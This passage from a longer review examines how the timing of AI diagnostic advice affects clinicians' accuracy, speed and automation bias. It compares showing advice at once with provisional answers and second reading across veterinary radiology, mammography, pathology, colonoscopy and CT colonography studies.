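Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The software gave every finding a confidence score from 0 to 100% and used a red triangle to flag those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this advice together with the image. The other eight had to answer before they could click a button to reveal it.

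When the software flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the advice at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing the advice. The difference was statistically significant at the loose cut-off of 0.1 that the researchers had set (one-sided P = 0.07), but would not be at the usual 0.05.

Findings close to the 60% threshold provide stronger evidence. Those scoring just below and just above it should look much alike, so a sudden rise in reports at that point suggests that the flag itself is influencing people. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for those who saw the advice at once and 11 percentage points for those who answered first (P < 0.01). Some of the smaller jump probably has another cause, since these radiologists changed very few answers after seeing the flags.

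The timing of the advice mattered mostly for non-critical findings. Radiologists reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings when they saw the advice at once and 65% when they answered before seeing it. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, but they plausibly suggest that radiologists may put more effort into judging a dangerous finding and think less about the flag.

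### Which advice the radiologists refused

The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the software's advice changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the software. They added a flagged finding 47 times and withdrew an unflagged one 18 times.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often the eight readers changed their findings to match the software's advice. Before seeing the advice, they had together left about 450 flagged findings unreported, and they then accepted about one in ten of these. They had also reported about 770 findings that the software did not flag, and they withdrew about one in 40 of these.

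Many of the refusals behind these low rates were justified. Only 52% of the software's flags were on findings that the reference standard counted as present. Each of these radiologists refused about 51 flags in the end but missed only about 15 present findings in total, so at least two-thirds of the flags they refused must have been wrong.

Their refusal to withdraw findings is harder to defend. Each radiologist kept about 94 unflagged findings, but the software had missed only about 16 true ones. So at least 78 of the 94 were false alarms by the reference standard.

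Fogliato and colleagues also compared accuracy when the software was right and when it was wrong, using only findings on which they expected radiologists to agree. When the software was right, accuracy was 96% if radiologists saw its advice immediately and 94% if they gave a provisional answer first. When it was wrong, the corresponding figures were 62% and 66%. The table below, calculated from their error rates, separates flagged findings from unflagged ones.

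| Share of findings that radiologists reported | Advice at once | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and flagged | 89% | 92% |
| Absent, but flagged | 41% | 36% |
| Absent, and not flagged | 4% | 6% |
| Present, but not flagged | 73% | 75% |

Radiologists who answered first did worse only on absent findings that the software had correctly left unflagged. These make up the great majority of decisions, however, so they determine the overall accuracy. For this set of findings, answering first led to extra false alarms that the radiologists did not withdraw. The one-way rule for mammography software would not have allowed them to do so.

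Across all 33 findings, accuracy was 91% with advice at once and 90% with a provisional answer first. The software alone reached 94%.

### A small sample and a disputed answer key

Gaps of two to four points between groups of 11 and 8 people are weak evidence. For accuracy when the software was wrong, the standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had estimated beforehand that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they sought. They also had no unaided readings from the radiologists who saw the advice immediately, so the group that answered first may already have been more inclined to report findings.

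The answer key is uncertain too. Between 10 and 13 radiologists had labelled each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them reported it. Fogliato and colleagues chose images on which these radiologists disagreed, with agreement of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If four of ten had reported a finding, it counted as absent, and anyone who then reported it was marked wrong. The software was also marked wrong if it flagged a subtle finding that most of the radiologists had overlooked, so some of the advice counted as wrong may have been correct.

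The conditions also differed from ordinary work. The radiologists had one image per dog and no clinical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

### Time and second opinions

Reading times did not differ reliably between radiologists who answered before seeing the advice and those who did not. The median times in the two groups were 139 and 152 seconds per image, and the averages were 189 and 191 seconds. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so a study of this size could have missed a substantial delay. The radiologists who answered first also often spent little time on the advice once it appeared, which would have kept their times down.

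Readers who made a provisional reading before seeing the software's advice liked the software less than those who saw the advice at once. They called the advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though chance could explain this difference (P = 0.11). When asked whether the software made them faster, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2.

Seeing the advice immediately may also have made radiologists more cautious when they disagreed with it. When they reported a critical finding that the software had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered before seeing the advice. A second opinion could catch a false alarm that the radiologist would otherwise keep, so Fogliato and colleagues may have understated the benefit of early advice by counting only final answers. But some radiologists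 never asked for a second opinion, so these rates depend heavily on a few people.

### When the software is better than the reader

An earlier study of breast ultrasound found a larger disadvantage to answering first. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three breast radiologists judged 500 lesions that had already been outlined, so they did not have to search for them. They rated each lesion, saw the software's estimate of how likely it was to be malignant, and rated it again. Four weeks later, they judged 450 of the lesions with the estimate visible from the start.

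| Area under the ROC curve | Unaided | Estimate after a first rating | Estimate from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

The software alone scored 0.865, well above any of the three. On average, they gained 0.03 when they rated the lesion first and 0.07 when they saw the estimate from the start. Only the latter gains were statistically significant. This matches the earlier arithmetic for advice on dates, in which a judge who sticks to a first answer loses most when the advisor is much more accurate.

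Barinov and colleagues argue that the order of the reader's own reading and the software's advice matters more for diagnosis than for detection. A reader looking for lesions can add the software's marks to their own list without retracting anything, whereas a reader who has just called a lesion benign has to admit a mistake to accept advice that it is malignant. This argument doesn't consider how early marks may affect the search itself, which the trials of marks in CT test more directly.

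The design may have exaggerated the difference. All three radiologists first did the session in which they rated each lesion before seeing the software's estimate, so they had more practice by the session that showed the estimate from the start. They had also seen the estimate for each lesion four weeks earlier. The second session included 50 lesions without any estimate. Researchers could have used these to gauge roughly how much the radiologists improved through practice alone, but used them only to measure each radiologist's consistency. Some of the researchers also worked for Koios Medical, which makes the software. A larger study of Koios software, described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, found a smaller gain, from 0.83 to 0.87, among 15 physicians.

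The radiologists' ratings also became more alike when the estimate was visible from the start. The correlation between any two radiologists' ratings was then 0.62 to 0.75, while the correlation between one radiologist's own unaided ratings, four weeks apart, was only 0.53 to 0.60. The radiologists therefore agreed with each other more than they had agreed with their own unaided ratings, presumably because they were all following the same software. In a clinic with double reading, agreement between two such radiologists would be a poor check on the software's errors.

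### Making people think before they see the advice

Asking for a provisional answer is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts a person's routine to make them think. Other kinds show advice only on request or make the person wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared cognitive forcing functions with simpler designs that showed the software's recommendation with an explanation. People relied less on wrong recommendations when they used the forcing designs.

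People tended to prefer the designs they performed worse with. The designs that improved performance mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital that introduced one might therefore help the readers who were already inclined to check the software and annoy the rest. The veterinary radiologists' low ratings are consistent with this, although these radiologists were experts, unlike the participants in most such experiments.

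Studies of lay people's predictions give little reason to expect that recording a provisional reading first has a large effect on accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) found people predicted slightly better when they had to record their own prediction before seeing the software's. In a similar experiment in 2021, Fogliato and two other colleagues found no difference in accuracy or in how closely people followed the advice.

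### Pathologists under time pressure

Newer work with medical experts gives a better idea of how often wrong advice overturns a right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again, this time with a software estimate in view. In both rounds they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

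The software reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Laboratories also need to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for genetic testing. For this, the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice 38 times, and from a wrong answer to a right one after right advice 29 times. The average error could still fall because many estimates could move slightly closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line.

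Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates made with the software and report a rate of 7%. This understates the risk from a wrong recommendation, because a harmful change could happen only when the expert had been right and the software was wrong. But some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without advice.

There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Under pressure, the experts gave the software's figure almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate (0.48 against 0.50). More experienced experts relied less on the software's figure.

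The experiment did not compare the two orders. The experts had made their unaided estimates two weeks before they saw the advice, so they had no fresh answer to defend. They moved about halfway towards the software's figure, whereas the veterinary radiologists, whose own answers were on the screen, hardly changed them. Adjusting a percentage is easier than reversing a yes-or-no answer, so commitment to an earlier answer can't explain the whole difference. If haste does increase reliance on advice, a provisional answer could be most useful in a busy clinic, but readers there are also most likely to enter one carelessly.

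### Reluctance without a provisional answer

Radiologists can underuse advice that appears alongside the image, even when nobody asks them to commit to an answer first. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper revised in November 2025, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without advice from software that was more accurate than 78% of them. The experiment did not vary whether radiologists saw the advice before or after giving a first answer on the same reading, so it cannot show whether that order matters.

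The radiologists moved their estimates towards the software's and were no more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reader, who combines all the information correctly and gives a weight of 1 to both the software and the reader's own judgment. The radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.87 and the software 0.26. They also treated the software's estimates as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

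The advice helped when the software was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the software was unsure. A provisional answer might protect readers from the unsure advice, but it would probably also make them slower to accept the confident advice. Hiding predictions in the uncertain middle range would remove the harmful advice and keep the useful advice, without requiring a provisional answer.

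### Advice before the evidence

When advice comes later, the reader has both committed to an answer and seen more of the evidence. A shopping experiment separates these two changes. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people read a product description and rated the product. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in random order, and rated the product again after each. Everyone had therefore recorded an opinion before seeing any advice.

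The summary still had much more influence when it came before the reviews, moving people's attitude by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

Recording an opinion first gave participants little protection here, perhaps because the opinion was based only on a product description. Having read the reviews protected them better. If this carries over to images, a radiologist who clicks "normal" after a glance to unlock the software's advice will be easier to mislead than one who has searched the whole image. That is far from certain, because the participants were online volunteers choosing products such as dog leads for an imaginary friend, and their ratings had no right or wrong answers.

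People also underestimated the summary's effect. Wang and colleagues found that it had more influence than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. Asking readers whether the software swayed them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

### How often the software must be wrong

In the veterinary study, on findings where radiologists were expected to agree, answering before seeing the software's advice lowered accuracy by two points when the software was right and raised it by four when it was wrong. These figures give a rough estimate that the two orders would be equally accurate if the software were wrong one time in three. Across all 33 findings, the software was right 94% of the time. At that rate, seeing the advice at once would produce between one and two more correct answers per 100 than answering first.

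This calculation treats all errors as equal, but a clinic might accept several extra false alarms to avoid one missed tumour, or the reverse. The estimates behind the calculation are also so uncertain that the true break-even point could be far from one in three. Even so, as software improves, a provisional answer probably has fewer software errors to block and puts more correct advice at risk of being rejected.

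Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the advice at once but, when the finding is critical and the software's confidence is high, asking the radiologist to write down a reason for disagreeing. This would make both correct and wrong advice harder to dismiss, because the radiologist has to explain a disagreement but not an agreement.

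## Concurrent marks and the shortening of independent search

The three breast radiologists in the study by Barinov and colleagues did best when they could see the software's estimate from the start, but someone had already outlined the lesions. In screening, radiologists have to find lesions themselves, and marks that appear with the image can affect where they look and when they stop searching.

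A coloured box stands out against grey tissue, so radiologists tend to look there first. After checking the marked places, they must decide how much of the rest to search, and nothing in the image shows when they have searched enough. Kunar describes Wolfe and Van Wert's theory that people set two thresholds, one for how long to look before giving up and one for how much evidence they need before reporting a target. When targets are rare, people give up sooner and want more evidence. In one experiment, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Targets are rare in screening, so radiologists are already inclined to stop early, and checking a few marks may make the search feel complete.

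### Where the saved time comes from

Marks can save time because the reader locates the target sooner, searches less of the unmarked image, or deliberates less over each suspicious spot. Locating the target sooner does no harm, but searching less leads to missed tumours, because only a reader who looks beyond the marks can find one the software left unmarked. Deliberating less does harm when the software is wrong, because the reader may then dismiss a cancer or recall a healthy woman.

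An average reading time combines all three, but a study of breast tomosynthesis gives some clues. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021), van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues had 18 American radiologists read 240 examinations, 65 of them with cancer, once unaided and once with software that showed marks from the start and scored each examination from 1 to 10. Half of the radiologists could jump from a mark in the overview image to the matching slice. They saved far more time than the others, so locating the marked slice faster probably accounts for much of the saving.

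Jumping to a slice can't account for all of the time saved. Among the radiologists who could do this, the saving was largest, about 30%, on examinations with the lowest scores, where the software has little to mark. On one such examination, of a woman without cancer, 17 of the 18 radiologists were faster with the software, and the average time fell from 36 to 19 seconds. They must have searched less or deliberated less.

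With the software, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.833 to 0.863 and average sensitivity from 74.6% to 79.2%, with no significant change in specificity. The six radiologists who saved at least a fifth of their time gained about 0.02 in area on average, while the three who took at least a fifth longer gained about 0.05. Each radiologist's change is uncertain by about 0.03, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The three who slowed down had also spent under 25 seconds per examination without the software, so the marks may have made hasty readers look longer.

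Marks also take time to check. AuntMinnie reports that in the 2026 Nottingham study of ten mammography readers, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the software showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Concurrent reading therefore saves the most time on images with few or no marks, which are also where detecting a cancer depends most on the reader's own search.

### Targets without a mark

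In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of untrained people as they searched noisy images for a target. Some people had marks on 75% of the targets, and others had no marks. Those with marks looked at less of the image, and when the marks mainly showed where a target might be, they missed more of the unmarked targets than people who had no marks.

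Kunar's experiments used mammograms and rarer targets. In each condition, students searched 1,000 mammograms, including 100 into which Kunar had inserted a cancer. Of those 100, 60 had a red box marking the cancer, 20 had a box only in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

When the boxes were visible from the start, the students missed 6% of correctly marked cancers and 29% overall. These rates imply that they missed between 40% and 64% of the cancers that were not correctly marked, depending on how Kunar averaged the three groups. When the boxes appeared only after a first answer, the same calculation gives 26% to 36%.

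Most of this difference came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. For cancers with no box, the order made no significant difference (P = 0.14), although 20 such cancers per student could have been too few to detect a moderate difference. An early mark in the wrong place may do more harm than no mark because it can lead the reader to find something there and stop searching.

The first search, undisturbed by a box, may have already found some of these cancers. Kunar suggests instead that students who had answered "no cancer" and then saw a box may have assumed that the computer had found something they had missed, and changed their answer without searching again. Their second answers took only half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first. Since they reported only whether a cancer was present, not where, changing their answer because of a wrongly placed box would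 still count as a detection. But such students should also have raised more false alarms on healthy mammograms with a box, and these were about equally common in both orders, so Kunar's explanation seems less likely.

In a separate experiment, students could choose to see the boxes after their first answer, and did so on only 34% of mammograms. They missed 32% of cancers, against 26% when the boxes were always visible from the start, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Leaving the choice to readers protects their first search, but it also means they don't see many useful marks. This experiment is weaker than the other because Kunar discarded 14% of the data, mostly because students answered too fast to have searched.

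Radiologists have years of practice and spend about half a minute on a mammogram rather than a second. The cancers Kunar used also came from four originals and were easy to recognise once seen. The experiments therefore provide evidence about cancers that readers fail to find, but very little about those they see and misjudge.

The Nottingham study tested professional readers on cases that included 14 cancers the software had missed. According to AuntMinnie, the readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software six weeks later, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six. With the software, they missed roughly 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found. In the worked example with independent errors, a loss of this size is just enough for concurrent marks to do net harm if readers accept 30% of the useful marks, but not if they accept 60%.

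Eye tracking found much smaller changes. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Changes of about 5% seem too small to explain by themselves the loss of nearly half of the detections. Readers probably looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them. However, these figures don't show how much of the breast readers looked at, so they can't rule out a less complete search.

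The drop from 71% to 39% may also overstate the harm. The session with the software always came second, and readers may have been less willing to recall anyone in it. On healthy mammograms with false marks, they cleared 39% of cases with the software and only 21% without it. One healthy woman's mammogram had three marks with scores of 35% or lower. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her unaided, but only two did after seeing the marks. The low scores may have reassured them, or they may have become less willing to recall anyone. The software also missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, a much larger share than a clinic would expect from good software.

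### Wrong categories

Software can also shorten deliberation without marking a location on the image. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

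| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did equally well when the software's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time.

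These percentages measure whether radiologists chose the correct category, not whether they missed cancers. Choosing a neighbouring category counted as wrong even when the difference might not have changed the woman's care. The radiologists also did not read the same mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from mammograms that were hard to categorise anyway. But the gap is large, and a less thorough search is an unlikely cause, since a category for the whole image doesn't draw the eye to one part of it. More plausibly, radiologists accepted the suggested category too readily.

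### How much the reader leaves for the software to find

Marks can add detections only if the software finds targets the reader misses. Researchers tested this with seven readers by varying how hard the targets were for people to find while keeping the software about equally good at finding them. They added simulated masses to 100 normal mammograms, once with low contrast and once with high contrast. The readers searched both sets unaided, in second reading and in concurrent reading. The table gives the share of masses found, with false reports per image in brackets.

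| | Low-contrast masses | High-contrast masses |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 73.5% (1.49) | 70.9% (1.34) |
| Readers unaided | 42.2% (0.43) | 75.3% (0.16) |
| Second reading | 54.0% (0.56) | 78.9% (0.22) |
| Concurrent reading | 59.4% (0.50) | 79.7% (0.26) |

Marks raised readers' sensitivity by 12 to 17 percentage points on the low-contrast set, where the software was much more sensitive than the readers, but by about four points on the high-contrast set, where readers were slightly better than the software. The gain should be larger where the software marks more of the masses that readers miss. If the errors were independent, the software would mark and unaided readers would miss about 42 in every 100 low-contrast masses, compared with about 18 in every 100 high-contrast masses.

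The order of reading mattered less. Readers found five percentage points more of the low-contrast masses with concurrent reading than with second reading (95% confidence interval 1 to 10), but the two orders did not differ significantly in either set on a measure that also accounts for false reports.

The table leaves out findings that readers rated below 50 on their scale of suspicion. When the researchers counted every finding, second reading did slightly better than concurrent reading, with 71.0% against 70.3% for low-contrast masses and 88.7% against 86.4% for high-contrast ones. Readers seem to have noted a few more masses when they searched first, but rated low-contrast masses as more suspicious when the marks were there from the start. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

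The experiment did not separate marked masses from unmarked ones, so it can't show how much independent search the readers gave up. The images also contained more than one mass on average, which gave readers a reason to keep looking after they found the first, but a screening radiologist almost never has that reason.

### The case for accurate software

Supporters of concurrent reading can reply that readers lose little by neglecting unmarked areas if the software marks nearly every cancer. The screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, gave its radiologists concurrent marks in March 2021. Two readers examine every mammogram there, and either can recall the woman. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,998 women screened in the year after the change with the same number of matched women from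 the year before. Readers found 108 cancers with the marks and 70 without, while the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. The software's highest-scoring mark was on the cancer in 101 of the 108 cases.

That would leave only seven cancers for the readers to find without the software's main mark. But the 108 include only cancers that readers found while looking at the marks. If a reader missed an unmarked cancer because the marks had shortened the search, that cancer would not be among the 108, so 101 of 108 probably overstates the software's sensitivity. The same problem affects the finding that only one of the 108 cancers was among the 7,917 examinations that the software rated low risk. Readers could see that rating and may have searched those images less carefully.

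The rise from 70 to 108 is also too large to attribute confidently to the marks. The comparison year began in March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting health care, and delayed screening could have left more cancers to find in the following year. The study covers only the first year with the marks, when cancers left over from earlier rounds temporarily raise the detection rate, as in Nishikawa's example.

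A Korean trial gives a better estimate of how many cancers depend on the reader's own search. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) followed 24,543 women screened at six hospitals, where a single breast radiologist read each mammogram. The trial tested second reading, not concurrent reading. The radiologists recorded an unaided decision, which they could not change later, before seeing the software's marks and making a final decision.

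| | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists unaided | 123 | 1,100 |
| Breast radiologists with marks | 140 | 1,113 |
| Software alone | 128 | 1,535 |
| General radiologists unaided | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologists with marks | 120 | 1,690 |

The breast radiologists found 17 more cancers with the marks, and the number of healthy women they recalled fell slightly, from 977 to 973. The general radiologists read the same mammograms in a simulation that did not affect the women's care. They found 25 more cancers with the marks but recalled 117 more healthy women, and they still failed to report at least eight cancers that the software had flagged.

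The trial did not measure the effect of concurrent marks, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The software flagged 128 cancers, so it missed at least 12 of the radiologists' 140. The radiologists presumably found those 12 by their own search. If concurrent marks had made them miss 45% of these, the share lost in the Nottingham study, they would have missed five or six cancers. The 17 extra detections would clearly outnumber those losses, so the supporters' reply holds on these numbers.

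This conclusion depends on the 17 being a fair estimate of the benefit. If the first pass was less careful, the 17 is too high. But careless first readings would have to account for about two-thirds of the 17 before the expected loss outweighed the gain. That seems unlikely for specialists with more than ten years of experience, though nobody has tested it.

Chang and colleagues have so far counted only cancers that screening detected. They plan to link their data to the national cancer register and, some time after 2026, report the cancers that surfaced after a clear screening. The omission could matter a good deal. In the Netherlands, where two radiologists read every mammogram, Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, puts the share of cancers that screening misses at about one in four. Some of those are not visible on the mammogram, but a thorough search and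 careful judgment matter most for the rest.

The estimate also assumes that the software stays as accurate as it was in the trial. Its performance can change when a hospital buys new equipment or screens a different population, and Chang and colleagues point out that clinics lack established procedures for detecting these changes. If the software began to mark fewer cancers, readers would have to find more of them unaided, and those who had learned to rely on the marks would be less used to searching without them.

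### Searching without marks after regular use

In mammography, it is hard to test whether regular use weakens that habit, because radiologists rarely go back to reading without the software. Colonoscopy offers a chance to test this. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel while software draws boxes around possible polyps on the live video, so the cues are concurrent.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI detection software at the end of 2021. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95%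 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the boxes and searched less thoroughly without them. But the patients and the workload also differed between the two periods. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the software, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier, which suggests that something else had changed. If the software helped at all, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time to look for them.

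Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have made less effort on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse. If the loss of skill is real, second reading would not fully protect against it, because a reader used to marks would also search less well on the unaided first pass.

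## Concurrent against second reading in lung CT and CT colonography

Much of the evidence on whether concurrent or second reading is better comes from CT scans of the lungs, which show nodules, and of the colon, which show polyps. The large mammography studies did not compare the two reading orders with the same software.

### Long searches with many small targets

Mascalchi, Picozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Single CT Appointment for Double Lung and Colorectal Cancer Screening*, describe lung CT slices no more than 1 mm thick, so lungs 30 cm tall fill at least 300 images. An experienced radiologist needs up to ten minutes to read them, although the scan itself takes seconds.

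CT colonography is harder to read. Staff inflate the bowel with gas and scan the patient twice, once face up and once face down. The radiologist then follows a long, folded tube through both sets of images, switching between flat slices and a three-dimensional view. Mascalchi and colleagues put the average reading time for a screening examination at 30 minutes. Because the search is so long, the choice between concurrent and second reading can add or save minutes per patient.

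Lung CT and CT colonography also suit reader experiments because the scans contain many targets. In one British lung screening study, 369 scans contained 694 nodules. The same number of screening mammograms would contain about two cancers. A few readers examining a hundred scans can therefore have hundreds of chances to miss a target. But most of these nodules and polyps would never harm anyone, so finding more of them may prevent few deaths.

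### Sixteen radiologists, three ways of reading

Taylor, Charman and colleagues (2008) made an early comparison of concurrent and second reading in *CT colonography*. They used stored scans, with colonoscopy findings and the consensus of three radiologists as the reference standard. Health Imaging's *Concurrent CAD utilization speeds CT colonography interpretations* reported the practical result that concurrent marks shortened reading time.

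Steve Halligan and colleagues then ran one of the largest trials of the time, *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection* (2011). Sixteen radiologists read the scans of 112 patients unaided, with concurrent marks and with second-reader marks, waiting at least a month between readings of the same case. The researchers randomised the order of the three methods, so practice should not have favoured any of them. Second reading significantly improved detection of both patients with polyps and individual polyps. Concurrent reading was less effective and improved detection only for polyps of 5 mm or smaller.

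Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, reanalysed 102 of these cases, which ten radiologists new to colonography had also read in an earlier study. Of these patients, 56 had at least one polyp and 46 had none. The table gives the results for the 16 experienced readers.

| | Unaided | Concurrent | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
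| Patients with polyps detected | 57.5% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Patients without polyps cleared | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Polyps of 6 mm or more found | 51.0% | 54.0% | 60.1% |
| Polyps of 5 mm or less found | 15.3% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| Net benefit over unaided reading | | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | | −1.9% to 8.3% | 1.2% to 10.5% |

The average reader detected about 32 of the 56 patients unaided, 35 with concurrent marks and 36 in second reading. Concurrent and second reading thus differed by little more than one patient per reader.

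Almost all of the difference in detection of individual polyps comes from the larger ones. Readers found six percentage points more of these with second reading than with concurrent reading, but only one point more of the small ones. This pattern would arise if readers searched less when the marks were shown from the start. Unaided readers found half of the larger polyps but few of the small ones, so searching less would mainly make them miss larger polyps that the software had not marked. But the analysis does not separate marked polyps from unmarked ones, so this explanation is a guess.

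### What a false alarm is worth

The net benefit in the table combines the gain in sensitivity and the loss of specificity into one number:

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/*W*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Here *p* is the share of people screened who have polyps, which Boone and colleagues set at 25%. For every person who has polyps, three do not, so a one-point change in specificity affects three times as many people as a one-point change in sensitivity. The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* corrects for this.

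*W* is the number of extra false positives that people would accept for one more true positive. In an earlier experiment, patients and health professionals chose between hypothetical tests, and on average they would accept six extra false positives for one extra true positive.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 250 of whom have polyps. Second reading raises sensitivity by 6.9 points, which adds about 17 true detections, and lowers specificity by 2.0 points, which adds 15 false alarms. If six false alarms offset one true detection, the 15 false alarms offset 2.5 detections, and the net gain is nearly 15 detections, or about 6% of the people with polyps. Concurrent reading adds between 11 and 12 true detections and about 20 false alarms, for a net gain of eight detections, or about 3%.

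The weight of six is an average of very different opinions. Patients alone put it at 22, and an earlier analysis of some of the same data used an expert estimate of three. The choice of weight hardly affects the comparison between the two reading orders, because second reading did slightly better on both sensitivity and specificity. Its lead is about 3.0 points with a weight of three and 2.4 points with a weight of 22.

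Prevalence affects net benefit more. If only 5% of people had the lesion and the changes in accuracy stayed the same, the net benefit of second reading would shrink to about 0.6%, and concurrent reading would do net harm (about −4%). The published net benefits for polyps of 6 mm or more also fit a prevalence of 25%, but fewer people have polyps that large, so these figures probably slightly overstate the benefit of the marks.

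### Whether the two orders differ

Only second reading had a statistically significant net benefit for the experienced readers, and Boone and colleagues suggest that it is more accurate than concurrent reading. The significance tests don't establish this, because each compared one reading order with unaided reading, not with the other order. The difference between a significant result and a non-significant one can easily be due to chance.

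Boone and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 2.8-point gap in net benefit. If the two estimates were independent, their separate intervals would imply an interval of about −4 to +10 points for the gap. They aren't independent, since the same people read the same scans and both estimates use the same unaided readings as a baseline, so the true interval is narrower. But the correlation between the estimates would have to exceed about 0.8 for the interval to exclude zero.

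In the reanalysis, concurrent marks gave inexperienced readers a significant net benefit of 11.2% and experienced readers a non-significant one of 3.2%. These results could be misread in the same way, as evidence that the benefit differs between the groups. Here Boone and colleagues did test the difference, and it was not significant, with an interval from −0.9 to 16.6 points.

In another study, however, more readers improved in second reading than with concurrent marks. Mang, Bogoni and colleagues (2014), in *CT colonography*, tested seven radiologists who had each read between 40 and 150 colonographies. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD boosts polyp detection on CTC for intermediate readers too*, six of the seven (86%) improved in second reading and five (71%) with concurrent marks. But Boone and colleagues summarise the study as finding a significant improvement with both methods, especially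 with concurrent marks. The two accounts are compatible, because a count of readers who improved does not measure how much each improved.

The largest trials can't settle by size alone whether concurrent or second reading is better. *Effect of Computer-aided Detection for CT Colonography in a Multireader, Multicase Trial* (Dachman, Obuchowski and colleagues, 2010) found that second reading improved the overall performance of its 19 readers, but it did not test concurrent reading.

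The evidence on time is more consistent. Mang and colleagues also found concurrent reading significantly faster than second reading. Concurrent reading can still be slower than reading without software. Halligan's experienced radiologists averaged 7.9 minutes per case unaided and 8.7 minutes with concurrent marks, presumably because they searched as usual and checked the marks as well. For radiologists who work this way, concurrent marks save time only when compared with second reading.

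### Readers new to colonography

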